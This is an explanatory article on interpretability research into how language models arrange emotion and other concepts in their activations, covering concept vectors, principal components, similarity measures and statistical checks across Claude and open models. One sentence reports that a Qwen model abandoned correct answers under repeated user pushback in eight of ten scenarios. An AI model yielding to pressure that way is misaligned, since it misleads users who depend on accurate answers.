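# Shared geometry of concepts in neural networks, and how to interpret it

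## Concepts as positions inside a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts during training. When a trained network runs, it turns each piece of input into long lists of other numbers. Researchers can treat each list as a position in space, and the positions of related concepts often form a regular shape. For example, months form a ring, places form a rough map, and emotions spread out by how pleasant and intense they are.

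Networks that different companies built separately tend to arrange concepts in a similar shape. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) recorded where twelve small language models (networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text) placed the same twenty emotions and a neutral state. Between models from five of the six families, the pattern of similarities correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means that both models rank all the pairs of emotions identically by similarity. The sixth family, Google's Gemma-3 1B, matched the others much less well. Nobody designed the common pattern, because people specify how a model learns and not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so the agreement needs an explanation.

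### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each token in a fixed table. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position alone. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes the step from one layer to the next as a sum, where x is the list at one position:

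next x = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x))

Both blocks add to x rather than overwrite it, so the list at any depth is the starting list plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Most work on emotions uses activations from the residual stream. The length of the list is the model's width, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The smallest of Google's Gemma 2 models has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, so a 150-token story produces about nine million numbers, and almost none of them has a meaning on its own.

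### A concept as a direction

Any single activation mixes the topic of a sentence with its grammar, its tone and much else. To isolate one ingredient, researchers average. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion: 171 emotions, 100 topics, twelve stories for each combination. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

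vector for joy = average activation on joy stories − average activation across all emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being in English and being stories. This leaves a concept vector, a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. The wider field uses directions in the same way. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in activation space that corresponds to an interpretable concept.

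Because of the subtraction, the vector for joy depends on which other emotions are in the set. If a researcher drops ten sad emotions, every remaining vector shifts. The vectors also sum to zero by construction, so some pairs must point away from each other whatever the concepts are, but it is still a finding that joy and sadness are one of those pairs.

Researchers mostly measure how alike two concept vectors are with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, they multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at a right angle and score 0, while (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions and score −1. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on direction.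 In Claude, the vectors for fear and anxiety have a high cosine similarity, and those for joy and sadness have a negative one.

### What "low-dimensional" means

A set of 171 vectors with thousands of entries each could in principle vary in 170 independent ways. Principal component analysis shows how many of those ways account for most of the variation. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors spread out most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread, and so on. Barez and colleagues trace the method's use on the internal states of language networks back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed a small network's states word by word through a sentence.

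If the 171 emotion vectors spread evenly in all 170 directions, each component would account for about 0.6 percent of the variance (the squared spread). In Claude, the first accounts for 26 percent and the second for 15 percent. An arrangement is low-dimensional when a few directions account for most of the variation. This is a matter of degree, since 59 percent of the variance in Claude's emotion vectors lies outside the two dimensions that published plots usually show.

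A less misleading single number is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions effectively share the variance. It equals 1 if one component holds all the variance and k if k components hold equal shares. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) reports values for six Gemma 2 models, from 6.9 in the small ones to 8.4 in the large, without error bars. Seven or eight directions is far fewer than 170 but more than the two that a flat plot can show.

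Principal component analysis uses only the vectors, so the components it finds have no labels. A researcher gives a component a name such as "pleasantness" after comparing the order of the concepts along it with external data, in this case human ratings.

### Lines, circles and planes

Years of history lie in order along a curve. The curve bends through several dimensions, but a single number, the date, determines a year's position on it.

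Language models can represent the months as points on a circle, with December next to January. A single direction can't capture this shape, because a straight line would put those two months at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used circles like this as evidence against the then-common assumption that a model stores every concept along its own line.

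Emotions spread over a plane, with valence (how pleasant the emotion is) on one axis and arousal (how intense or activated it is) on the other.

These words describe how a handful of points lie relative to one another, and they can suggest more structure than is there. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested the weekday circle. The study took short excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, swapped in each of the other six days, and compared the activations at that last word. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together and did not systematically move a day around the ring into the gaps between days. The seven points form a ring, but ordinary text gives little sign that positions between Monday and Tuesday stand for anything.

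### Static word embeddings and co-occurrence

Long before current language models, researchers made word vectors from co-occurrence counts alone. Two words co-occur when they appear within a fixed-size window of text. A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector computed from these co-occurrences, so words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. The word "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) stresses that well-known methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn only from co-occurrence.

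Activations depend on context. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. Activations along the emotion vectors did not clearly differ between the two versions in the early layers, but in the later layers the activation along the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous dose. A static embedding could not capture this change, because it gives the word "great" the same vector in both messages.

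Static embeddings are simple enough that a theorist can derive exactly what shape the vectors should form from co-occurrence counts. They also serve as a control. If a researcher averages fixed vectors instead of activations over the same stories, the resulting arrangement cannot depend on the network having processed any context. Sofroniew and colleagues expected such a test to show a structure similar to the one in Claude, and did not consider their own plot surprising. Hollowell's earlier *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) ran a version of the test on the largest Gemma 2 and found that the fixed vectors already produced much of the emotion arrangement, except for arousal.

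That control used the model's own input embedding table, which is static but differs somewhat from older word embeddings. The table was trained together with all the layers above it, so its entries may contain more information than co-occurrence counts would provide.

### Training text and stimulus text

Developers train a model such as Claude in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a large body of mostly human writing. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches it to answer as a helpful assistant, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Comparing the two versions shows in which phase an arrangement of concepts arose. In the five model families that agreed in Jeong's study, the emotion patterns of the base and tuned versions correlated above 0.91, so most of the pattern in those models was in place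 before post-training.

A model's training text is everything it learned from. Stimulus text is the stories researchers feed to a finished model to read its activations, such as the 205,200 Claude-written stories Hollowell fed to each Gemma model. The two are easy to confuse, especially when a language model wrote the stimuli, but they offer different explanations for why two models have similar concept geometry. The models may have learned similar geometry from similar training texts, or some of the similarity may come from measuring both with the same stories.

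Two papers found that the measured arrangement of emotion concepts can depend on the stimuli used. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models with two sets of stories, each written by a different model. The pleasantness axis appeared in both models, but the intensity axis depended on which model wrote the stories. Its correlation with human ratings reached 0.45 with one set and stayed below 0.21 with the other. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied six emotions using both pictures and stories. The median similarity between arrangements was 0.95 across models given the same stimuli, but only 0.66 across different stimuli given to the same model.

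### Why only relations can be compared

The individual numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting the weights to match, would not change what the model does. There is therefore no reason to expect the 17th number in one model to correspond to the 17th in another, and models of different widths do not even have the same number of entries in their activations. Xing and colleagues found that the vectors for the same emotion in two models, Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, had cosine similarities near zero, as unrelated vectors would.

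Rotating a model's axes, however, doesn't change the angles between its concept vectors. If fear is close to anxiety and far from joy, it stays that way. Similarly, two maps of France can differ in orientation and scale, so that their grid references never match, and still both show Lyon closer to Geneva than to Brest. Researchers therefore compare the pattern of distances and angles among a set of concept vectors, or look for a rotation that aligns one model's vectors with another's. Xing and colleagues fitted such a rotation on five emotions and used it to predict the sixth. The mean cosine between the predicted and true vectors was 0.31, compared with about zero for random controls, which indicates a real but loose correspondence.

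### Three questions, and three sources of agreement

A plot can show a clear arrangement of concepts even if the model itself doesn't contain that arrangement. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes, which are simple predictors, to read latitude and longitude from the activations of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and obtained a recognisable map of the world. They explained that a probe could produce such a map even if the model held only a separate, unrelated direction for each country, because the probe could learn each country's place from the true coordinates used in training. The geography would then come entirely from the probe. When they left whole countries out of the training data, the probe still placed them in roughly the right direction but not in the right spot. They took this as weak evidence that the model itself holds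 some of the layout.

Finding an arrangement of concepts in a model does not show that the model uses it. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles formed by weekdays and months in two models and found that the models do rely on them for calendar arithmetic. They also cite an earlier result in which numbers up to 100 lay along a U shape that had no causal role. Models that share an arrangement can also behave differently. Two of Jeong's models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, had emotion patterns that correlated at 0.81, but under repeated pushback from a user, Qwen abandoned a correct answer in eight of ten scenarios and Llama in two. This is only one pair of models, but it is a reason not to infer a model's behaviour from a plot of its concepts.

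There are three candidate explanations for why models agree. The agreement may come from the statistics of text. Karkada and colleagues argue that the shapes follow from how often words co-occur, and that models converge because written language has much the same regularities across samples. The agreement may instead come from the world, if models that compress enough text end up representing what the text is about. Gurnee and Tegmark tend to favor this explanation. Or part of the agreement may come from the measurement, through shared stimulus text, the subtraction of averages, or a probe that itself introduces geographic structure.

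These explanations can all be true at once. January is cold in much of the world, so people write about snow in January and February, and a model trained on that writing learns the link from the statistics of the text. A measuring procedure that feeds every model the same sentences about winter could then make the models look more alike than they are. The explanations are harder to separate for emotions, because the world includes both how people feel and the conventions by which they write about feeling, and these are hard to tell apart from text alone. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when one thing changes and the rest stays the same, for instance when someone deletes every sentence that mentions two months together, or trains one network on words and another on pictures.

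## How an arrangement is measured and compared between models

To test such predictions, researchers must keep the measurement the same while something else changes. A four-step procedure that Sofroniew and colleagues used on Claude is the main reference point in recent work on emotions. Each step removes something that would obscure the arrangement, but can also distort it.

### From labelled stories to concept vectors

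The first step is to collect stimulus text with known labels. Sofroniew and colleagues used stories on the same topics for every emotion, so two emotion vectors cannot differ merely because one emotion has more stories about weddings. The stories also had to convey the emotion without naming it, so that a joy vector would not mainly represent the word "joy". *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* repeated the procedure on the largest Gemma 2 with newly generated stories. In a check of 300 of these stories, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and none contained its name.

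This design can't remove the writer's habits in portraying an emotion. If frightened characters usually have pounding hearts, the fear vector will partly represent pounding hearts. The replication found signs of this in the twenty passages of ordinary text that most strongly activated each of sixteen fear-related vectors. These 320 entries contained only 72 distinct peaks, often on words for bodily symptoms. However, pounding hearts are also common in most other writing about frightened people.

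The second step is to average the activations, first within each story and then across all the stories for a concept:

a(s) = mean activation over the tokens of story s, from the 50th token onward

m(c) = mean of a(s) over all the stories for concept c

Sofroniew and colleagues start averaging activations at the 50th token because the emotion should be apparent by then. Averaging over 1,200 stories per emotion mostly cancels out the details of individual plots, but it also discards variety within a concept. If half the anger stories are about shouting and half about cold resentment, the mean lies somewhere between the two and may describe neither. Jeong instead used only the activation at the last token of each passage. That activation can reflect everything earlier in the passage, but it also depends on which word or punctuation mark comes last.

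The third step subtracts the grand mean g, the average of m(c) over all the concepts:

v(c) = m(c) − g

The subtraction removes what all the stories share, but it makes each vector depend on which other concepts are in the set. Some researchers instead subtract n, the mean activation on neutral text, which gives m(c) − n = v(c) + (g − n). The extra term, g − n, is the same for every concept and tends to raise all the cosines. Two studies could therefore report quite different cosines for joy and sadness from identical activations. The straight-line distances between concepts do not change, because the extra term cancels when one vector is subtracted from another.

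The fourth step is a cleanup. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. They ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, computed the principal components of those activations, and kept the leading ones, u₁ to uₖ, that together explained half the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those directions:

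w(c) = v(c) − (v(c)·u₁)u₁ − … − (v(c)·uₖ)uₖ

Here v(c)·u₁ is the length of v(c) along u₁. Hollowell suggests that the removed directions mostly encode generic properties such as word frequency, text length and formatting, but did not measure what they encode.

The cleanup may also remove differences between emotions, because neutral text can vary in some of the same ways. For example, neutral dialogues vary in politeness, which also helps to separate gratitude from contempt. If one of the removed directions encodes politeness, the cleanup will move those two emotions closer together.

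The effect of the cleanup depends on the vectors. In the largest Gemma 2 base model, it removed 18 percent of the variance and raised the first component's correlation with human valence ratings only from 0.68 to 0.72. It had a much larger effect on the emotion vectors Hollowell built from the static input embeddings of the two smaller Gemma sizes. There it raised the first component's correlation with valence from below 0.08 to about 0.5, but lowered the second component's correlation with arousal. A careful study therefore reports results with and without the cleanup, as Sofroniew and colleagues did when they noted that their qualitative findings held for the raw vectors.

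The researcher must also choose a layer. Sofroniew and colleagues used one about two-thirds of the way through Claude. Jeong searched each model for the layer where the emotion vectors had the lowest average cosine similarity with one another, and found it between 25 and 58 percent of the way through, depending on the model. A fixed depth may miss the layer where a particular model separates emotions best. A search avoids that problem, but a researcher who chooses a layer for its clear separation cannot then count that separation as a finding.

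### How axes get their names

To name the principal components, Sofroniew and colleagues used human ratings from a 1977 study by the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions. The ratings are not used to compute the components, so the procedure does not favor agreement between the two. For 45 emotions, the correlation between the ratings and an arbitrary ordering is typically about 0.15 above or below zero. In the largest Gemma 2 base model, the second component correlated with arousal at 0.67, far outside that range.

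Researchers can also compare a whole map with the ratings. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used multidimensional scaling, which places concepts on a flat map so that the distances match those in the model as closely as possible. The study compared the map at each layer with a map drawn from human valence and arousal scores. The two matched significantly better than chance at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B, though the match was not necessarily close.

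The alternative is to fit an axis to the ratings in advance. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used ridge regression, which finds the weighted combination of components that best predicts the ratings while penalising large weights. The first component alone correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while the fitted axes reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The model itself had rated the emotion words, so these figures measure how well its activations agree with its own answers and are only indirect evidence about human judgements.

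A high score from a fitted axis is weaker evidence of structure, because a regression can fit noise. In an ordinary regression on n concepts, k predictors unrelated to the ratings still explain, on average, a fraction k/(n − 1) of the variance. With 45 emotions, ten irrelevant components explain 10/44, or 23 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. With 44 components, the regression fits any ratings perfectly, and could even recover the alphabetical order of the emotions' names. Ridge regression's penalty reduces this problem but does not remove it.

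An unsupervised component that matches arousal shows that arousal is one of the main ways the emotion vectors differ, whereas a fitted axis shows only that some direction orders the emotions by arousal, and that direction might account for very little of the variation. In the largest Gemma 2, a supervised fit raised the arousal correlation from 0.67 to 0.89. Part of that gain probably reflects real structure, since the best combination of the second and third components alone reached 0.75. The correlation on the fitted emotions is not enough to tell how much, which would require predicting the ratings of emotions left out of the fit.

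Unsupervised axes also have a weakness, because they depend on which concepts are included. When *Replicating the Geometry* recomputed the components on random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two subsets out of three, and its median correlation with that component fell to 0.43. Small sets also look low-dimensional almost automatically. Xing and colleagues found that two components explained 55 to 75 percent of the variance among their six emotion vectors. But six vectors with their mean subtracted can vary in only five directions, so the top two components would explain at least 40 percent even without a dominant axis. A researcher who inspects several components and names the one that best matches the ratings has also done a little fitting, even without a regression.

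### Dissimilarity matrices and a worked example

The most common way to compare two models comes from neuroscience, where researchers also had no match between the units of one system and those of another. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed converting each system's activity into a dissimilarity matrix and comparing the matrices. For emotion vectors, the dissimilarity of two concepts is usually 1 minus their cosine. A set of n concepts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Jeong's 21 categories give 210 dissimilarities per model, and 171 emotions give 14,535.

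The researcher then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities, often with Spearman's correlation, which uses only their rank order. Ranking the pairs of concepts by cosine similarity instead of dissimilarity gives the same correlation, because it reverses the order of both lists.

| Pair | Cosine in model A | Rank | Cosine in model B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy–contentment | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
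| fear–sadness | 0.4 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| contentment–sadness | −0.3 | 3 | −0.2 | 3 |
| joy–fear | −0.5 | 4 | −0.3 | 4 |
| joy–sadness | −0.6 | 5 | −0.6 | 6 |
| contentment–fear | −0.7 | 6 | −0.5 | 5 |

The models disagree only about the order of the last two pairs. Each of those ranks differs by 1, so the squared differences add up to 2. With N = 6 pairs, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × 2 / (N(N² − 1)) = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94

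This looks like strong agreement. To find out how often chance would produce it, a researcher keeps model A as it is, shuffles the emotion labels in model B, and recomputes the correlation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the usual formula for the p value, the probability of a score at least this high if the labels did not matter:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

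Four emotions have only 24 possible labellings, including the real one, so a researcher can try them all. The p value can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.04, however well the models agree. Here it is 3/24, or 0.125, because three labellings give a correlation of at least 0.94. One of the three swaps joy with fear and contentment with sadness. On this evidence, joy in model A could just as well correspond to fear in model B. The correlation is high mostly because each model places the emotions in two close pairs that are far apart.

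The six cosines between four emotions are not independent, because each emotion appears in three of them and moving its vector changes all three. A researcher therefore has to shuffle the emotion labels rather than the cosines. Shuffling the cosines would treat them as independent and give a p value of 0.008, since only 6 of their 720 possible orderings would reach a correlation of 0.94. Six emotions have 720 labellings, which allows a p value as low as 0.0014, and with 21 emotions the number of labellings is no longer a practical limit.

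The second matrix can also come from a source other than a network, such as physical measurements. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* compared dissimilarities between neural responses to objects at different places on a screen with the physical distances between those places. To test the match, the study shuffled the location labels 1,000 times and counted the match as significant if it was closer than 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

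A dissimilarity matrix leaves out a good deal. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* says that a full matrix of distances captures the information any linear decoder could read, but not what individual neurons do. Cosines also leave out the lengths of the vectors, which may be relevant, since in the largest Gemma 2 the length of an emotion's vector correlated at 0.41 with its position on the valence component. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the dissimilarities, not their sizes. As Jeong points out, stretching or shifting a whole matrix linearly cannot change the result, so researchers can't use such an adjustment to correct for one model's cosines being more tightly bunched than another's.

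### Other measures of agreement

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) keeps more of the sizes. Put model A's activations in a matrix X with one row per concept or text, put model B's in Y with the rows in the same order, and subtract the average row from each. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY measures how one coordinate in model A varies together with one coordinate in model B. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, but long vectors and directions of large variance count heavily, so two models can score well by sharing one dominant axis and little else.

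If all the vectors in the four-emotion example have length 1, the CKA is 0.99. But two models would score exactly 1 if each placed the four emotions at right angles to one another, even though every pair of emotions would then be equally similar and there would be no structure to share. This is one reason for null calibration, which corrects a score using the score expected from shuffled data.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each concept, a researcher lists the k nearest concepts in each model and computes the share that appear in both lists, then averages this share over all concepts. In the example, with k = 1, joy and contentment are each other's nearest neighbour in both models, and so are fear and sadness, so the score is 1. The two pairs whose order differs are too far apart to affect it. Gröger and colleagues show that for n concepts, unrelated models would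 score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 1/3 for these four emotions but only 0.06 for 171 emotions and k = 10. The measure ignores everything beyond the nearest neighbours, so two models with the same near-synonyms for each emotion could score 1 even if only one of them places joy opposite sadness.

Procrustes alignment superimposes the two arrangements. It looks for the rotation R, possibly with a mirror reflection, that minimises the total squared distance between matching concepts:

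sum over concepts c of ‖R·a(c) − b(c)‖²

where a(c) and b(c) are the vectors for concept c in the two models. Researchers usually adjust for overall scale as well. The mismatch that remains after the best rotation is the disparity, and unlike a single correlation it can be broken down by concept to show which emotions moved. Hollowell applied the method to the plane of the first two components in six Gemma 2 models. The best rotation was never more than 2.2 degrees, so the axes already lined up, and the remaining differences came from the positions of individual emotions. A comparison restricted to that plane ignores the other components, which in these models hold more than half the variance.

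Alignment is a stricter test when the map is fitted on some concepts and tested on others. Hollowell divided the 171 emotions into five groups, fitted a map between two models on four of them, and used it to predict where the emotions in the fifth should lie. Each prediction was scored by ranking all 171 vectors in the second model by their closeness to it and recording the rank of the correct emotion. When the map went from the smallest Gemma 2 base model to the largest, whose activations have twice as many dimensions, every left-out emotion ranked first. None of 10,000 shuffled matchings of the emotions did as well.

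An unrestricted linear map between those two models would have more than ten million adjustable numbers and only about 137 emotions to fit, so it could fit them perfectly even if the models had nothing in common. Hollowell allowed only a rotation or reflection and one overall change of scale. When the second model is at least as wide as the first, such a map preserves every angle, so it can succeed only if the two arrangements are already alike.

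This kind of success is easier to achieve than it appears. Hollowell also took one model's vectors from half the story topics and the other model's from the other half, and the maps still worked. But word counts from the two halves, with no network or fitted map, matched about 88 percent of the emotions correctly. The stories for each emotion evidently have a distinctive vocabulary, and matching the emotions requires little more than that.

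### Checks against chance and noise

Researchers shuffle labels to test whether the matching between two sets of concepts matters. They also substitute random vectors to see what the procedure would produce from vectors that stand for no concept. *Replicating the Geometry* looked for the single token in ordinary text that most strongly activated each emotion vector. About half of these tokens were numerals, punctuation, blank space or function words such as "the", compared with 66 percent for 200 random directions. The emotion vectors therefore did better than chance, and much of their high share of such tokens comes from looking at extreme values rather than from a fault in the vectors.

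Two further checks measure how much a result depends on the particular sample. A researcher draws a new set of stories at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recomputes everything, then separately does the same with the concepts. In the largest Gemma 2 base model, resampling the stories changed the arousal correlation of 0.67 by about 0.01, but resampling the 45 rated emotions gave a 95 percent interval from 0.48 to 0.80. Rating more emotions would narrow that interval, while adding more stories would barely affect it. Resampling also cannot reveal a bias that all the stories share. Since van der Ben and colleagues found that the arousal axis depended on which model wrote the stories, a thorough study needs stories from a second model.

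Arrangements from two models should not be expected to match more closely than arrangements from one model computed on different samples of stories. To estimate this ceiling, a researcher can split the stories into halves, compute one model's arrangement from each half, and compare the two. The estimate comes out slightly too low because each half has fewer stories than the full set. Hollowell used resampled sets of stories instead. In 95 percent of cases, one model's dissimilarity matrices from two such sets agreed at 0.9976 or higher, on a scale where 1 means identical. Matrices from different Gemma 2 models agreed at 0.992 to 0.996, so the models are very similar, but the differences between them are larger than sampling noise.

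A score that looks poor can also turn out to be reasonable when compared with its ceiling. Hollowell sorted each model's emotions into ten families with a clustering method that starts from random points. Agreement between models, scored from 0 for chance to 1 for identical families, was 0.53 to 0.81. But running the method twice on the same model gave only about 0.66 to 0.72 on average, so the modest agreement between models comes more from the clustering method than from differences between the models.

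The agreement one model achieves across two halves of the stories is a fair ceiling for agreement between two models only if the two models read different stories. When both read the same ones, any quirk in those stories can shift both arrangements in the same direction, and the agreement between models may exceed the ceiling. Giving each model a different half of the topics, as Hollowell did for the fitted maps, prevents this.

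Because researchers can choose among many layers, cleanup steps and measures, it helps to write down predictions before seeing any data. Hollowell preregistered the prediction that the first component would hold a larger share of the variance in larger models, with one percentage point as the smallest change that would count. The share instead fell from 31.6 percent in the smallest base model to 26.7 percent in the largest.

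Hollowell also predicted that the arousal correlation would rise with size. It rose by 0.17, but the registered test gave p = 0.24. An unregistered test, which accounted for both correlations using the same 45 emotions, gave p ≈ 0.00001. Hollowell still treated the rise as a lead rather than a finding, and another check supported that caution by showing that the rise depended on the choice of layer in the smallest model. The registered rule was to use the layer two-thirds of the way through the model's 26 layers, which is 17.33, rounded to 17. At layer 18, the rise shrank to 0.01.

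## The arrangement of emotions found in Claude and in open models

### Russell's circumplex and the ratings behind it

Psychologists described emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated they are) long before anyone built a language model. In 1980 James Russell proposed that emotions lie roughly in a circle on these two axes, a layout he called the circumplex. Excitement is at the upper right because it is pleasant and highly activated, and calm is at the lower right. Fear is at the upper left and gloom at the lower left, since both are unpleasant and they differ only in arousal.

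The usual benchmark is the ratings Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977. According to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, 300 people rated 151 emotion terms on scales that run between opposite adjectives, like those Charles Osgood used in the 1950s. Osgood had found that people's judgements of words in general vary mostly by how good and how active the thing named seems. A pleasantness axis is therefore a general feature of how people judge words, and a model trained on human writing has many chances to learn it.

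The ratings are respondents' judgments of words, not measurements of their pulse or reports of what they were feeling at the time. When a component in a language model correlates with these ratings, the model orders emotion words much as English speakers do, but the correlation cannot show that the order reflects anything beyond language.

Psychologists also disagree about whether two axes are enough. Russell and Mehrabian's scheme has a third axis, dominance, which is roughly how much in control a person feels. Neither Anthropic's study nor Hollowell's replication tested it. In 2017 Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner sorted people's reports of their emotions into 27 categories that blend into one another.

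### The arrangement in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues found fear and panic at one end of Claude's first component, which explains 26 percent of the variance, and joy and optimism at the other. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, position on this component correlated with rated valence at 0.81. The second component, which explains 15 percent, had serene and reflective states at one end and both angry and playful ones at the other. Anger and playfulness have little in common except that both are lively, which fits an arousal axis. This component's correlation with rated arousal was 0.66.

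Forty-five emotions leave a good deal of uncertainty. The standard interval for a correlation r over n items uses Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For valence, z is 1.127 with a standard error of 0.154, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.825 to 1.429, which corresponds to correlations from 0.68 to 0.89. The same calculation for arousal gives correlations from 0.45 to 0.80. The two intervals overlap, so these figures alone don't establish that Claude's first component follows valence more closely than its second follows arousal.

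Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common. By this measure, rated valence accounts for about 66 percent of the variation in the 45 emotions' positions on the first component, and rated arousal accounts for about 44 percent on the second. More than half of the variation on the second component therefore comes from something else, which may include noise in the ratings.

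Related emotions also grouped together. K-means, a method that groups nearby vectors, sorted the emotion vectors into ten clusters. One cluster held joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. The similarities between emotions changed little from the early-middle layers to the late ones. The axes were less stable, because arousal lay on a mixture of the second and third components that varied by layer.

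Sofroniew and colleagues presented these results as a sanity check on their vectors rather than a discovery. They thought a simple embedding model might show similar structure from the emotion words alone.

### Valence in open models

In the closest replication, Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry* (September 2026), the first component of Gemma 2 27B ran from terrified, hysterical and frightened to optimistic, kind and cheerful. It correlated with valence at 0.72. Resampling the rated emotions gave an interval from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's 0.81, so the two results are compatible. Comparing the models emotion by emotion would be more sensitive, but Anthropic has published Claude's position for each emotion only as a point in a plot. Hollowell used the base version of Gemma, so its valence axis must come from pretraining.

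The first component accounted for 26.7 percent of the variance, almost the same share as in Claude. This match is less impressive than it looks, because both studies used the same 171 words and the same story-writing model. The share depends on the words chosen, so a list with more synonyms for terror and bliss would tend to give valence a larger share in any model.

A month later Hollowell extended the work to six Gemma 2 models. The table adds Anthropic's figures for Claude as a reference.

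| Model | Variance on first component | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 31.6% | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 31.9% | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 29.8% | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 29.2% | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 26.7% | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | 27.3% | 0.772 | 0.578 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 0.81 | 0.66 |

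The valence correlations all fall between 0.71 and 0.78, although the largest model has more than ten times as many weights as the smallest. The six models also match one another closely. Their tables of pairwise similarities agreed at above 0.99, and Hollowell's fitted maps placed the correct emotion at a median rank of 1 out of 171 in all fifteen pairs of models. Only one of the 2,565 predictions missed, though word counts alone did nearly as well. The six models are also not independent tests, because they share a tokenizer and training data, and Google trained the two smaller sizes to imitate a larger model.

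Van der Ben and colleagues tested two models with less in common: Apertus-8B, a Swiss model with public training data, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. They used the same 171 emotions but only nine stories for each, whereas the studies of Claude and Gemma 2 used 1,200. They compared the components with human ratings from the NRC lexicon, a much larger and more recent collection than Russell and Mehrabian's. At the best layer, the first component's correlation with valence was between 0.72 and 0.83 for every combination of model and story set.

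Those are the highest values from a search over 31 layers in one model and 40 in the other, and the results varied greatly by layer. In Apertus the correlation stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose past 0.6 about two-thirds of the way through. In Gemma-4-E4B it reached 0.83 at layer 16 with one set of stories and fell to 0.14 at layer 17. At layer 28, which the Claude study's two-thirds rule would select, it was 0.10 with that set and 0.02 with the other, so the first component was not a valence axis there.

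Gemma-4-E4B may still represent pleasantness (valence) after the drop. Its emotion arrangements at any two layers had a CKA of at least 0.73, with no sharp break near layer 17. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the information about valence survives. Another direction may have replaced valence as the one with the most variance, but they correlated only the first component with valence, so their results can't confirm this.

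All the stories so far came from language models. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* instead used Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset, which human annotators had labelled with 27 emotions and a neutral class. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component correlated with valence at 0.89, but the valence scores came from the model itself. The study also tested its fitted axes on 44,728 words that people had rated. Positions on the valence axis correlated with the human ratings at 0.71, which was a more demanding test because the axis was derived from only 27 emotions.

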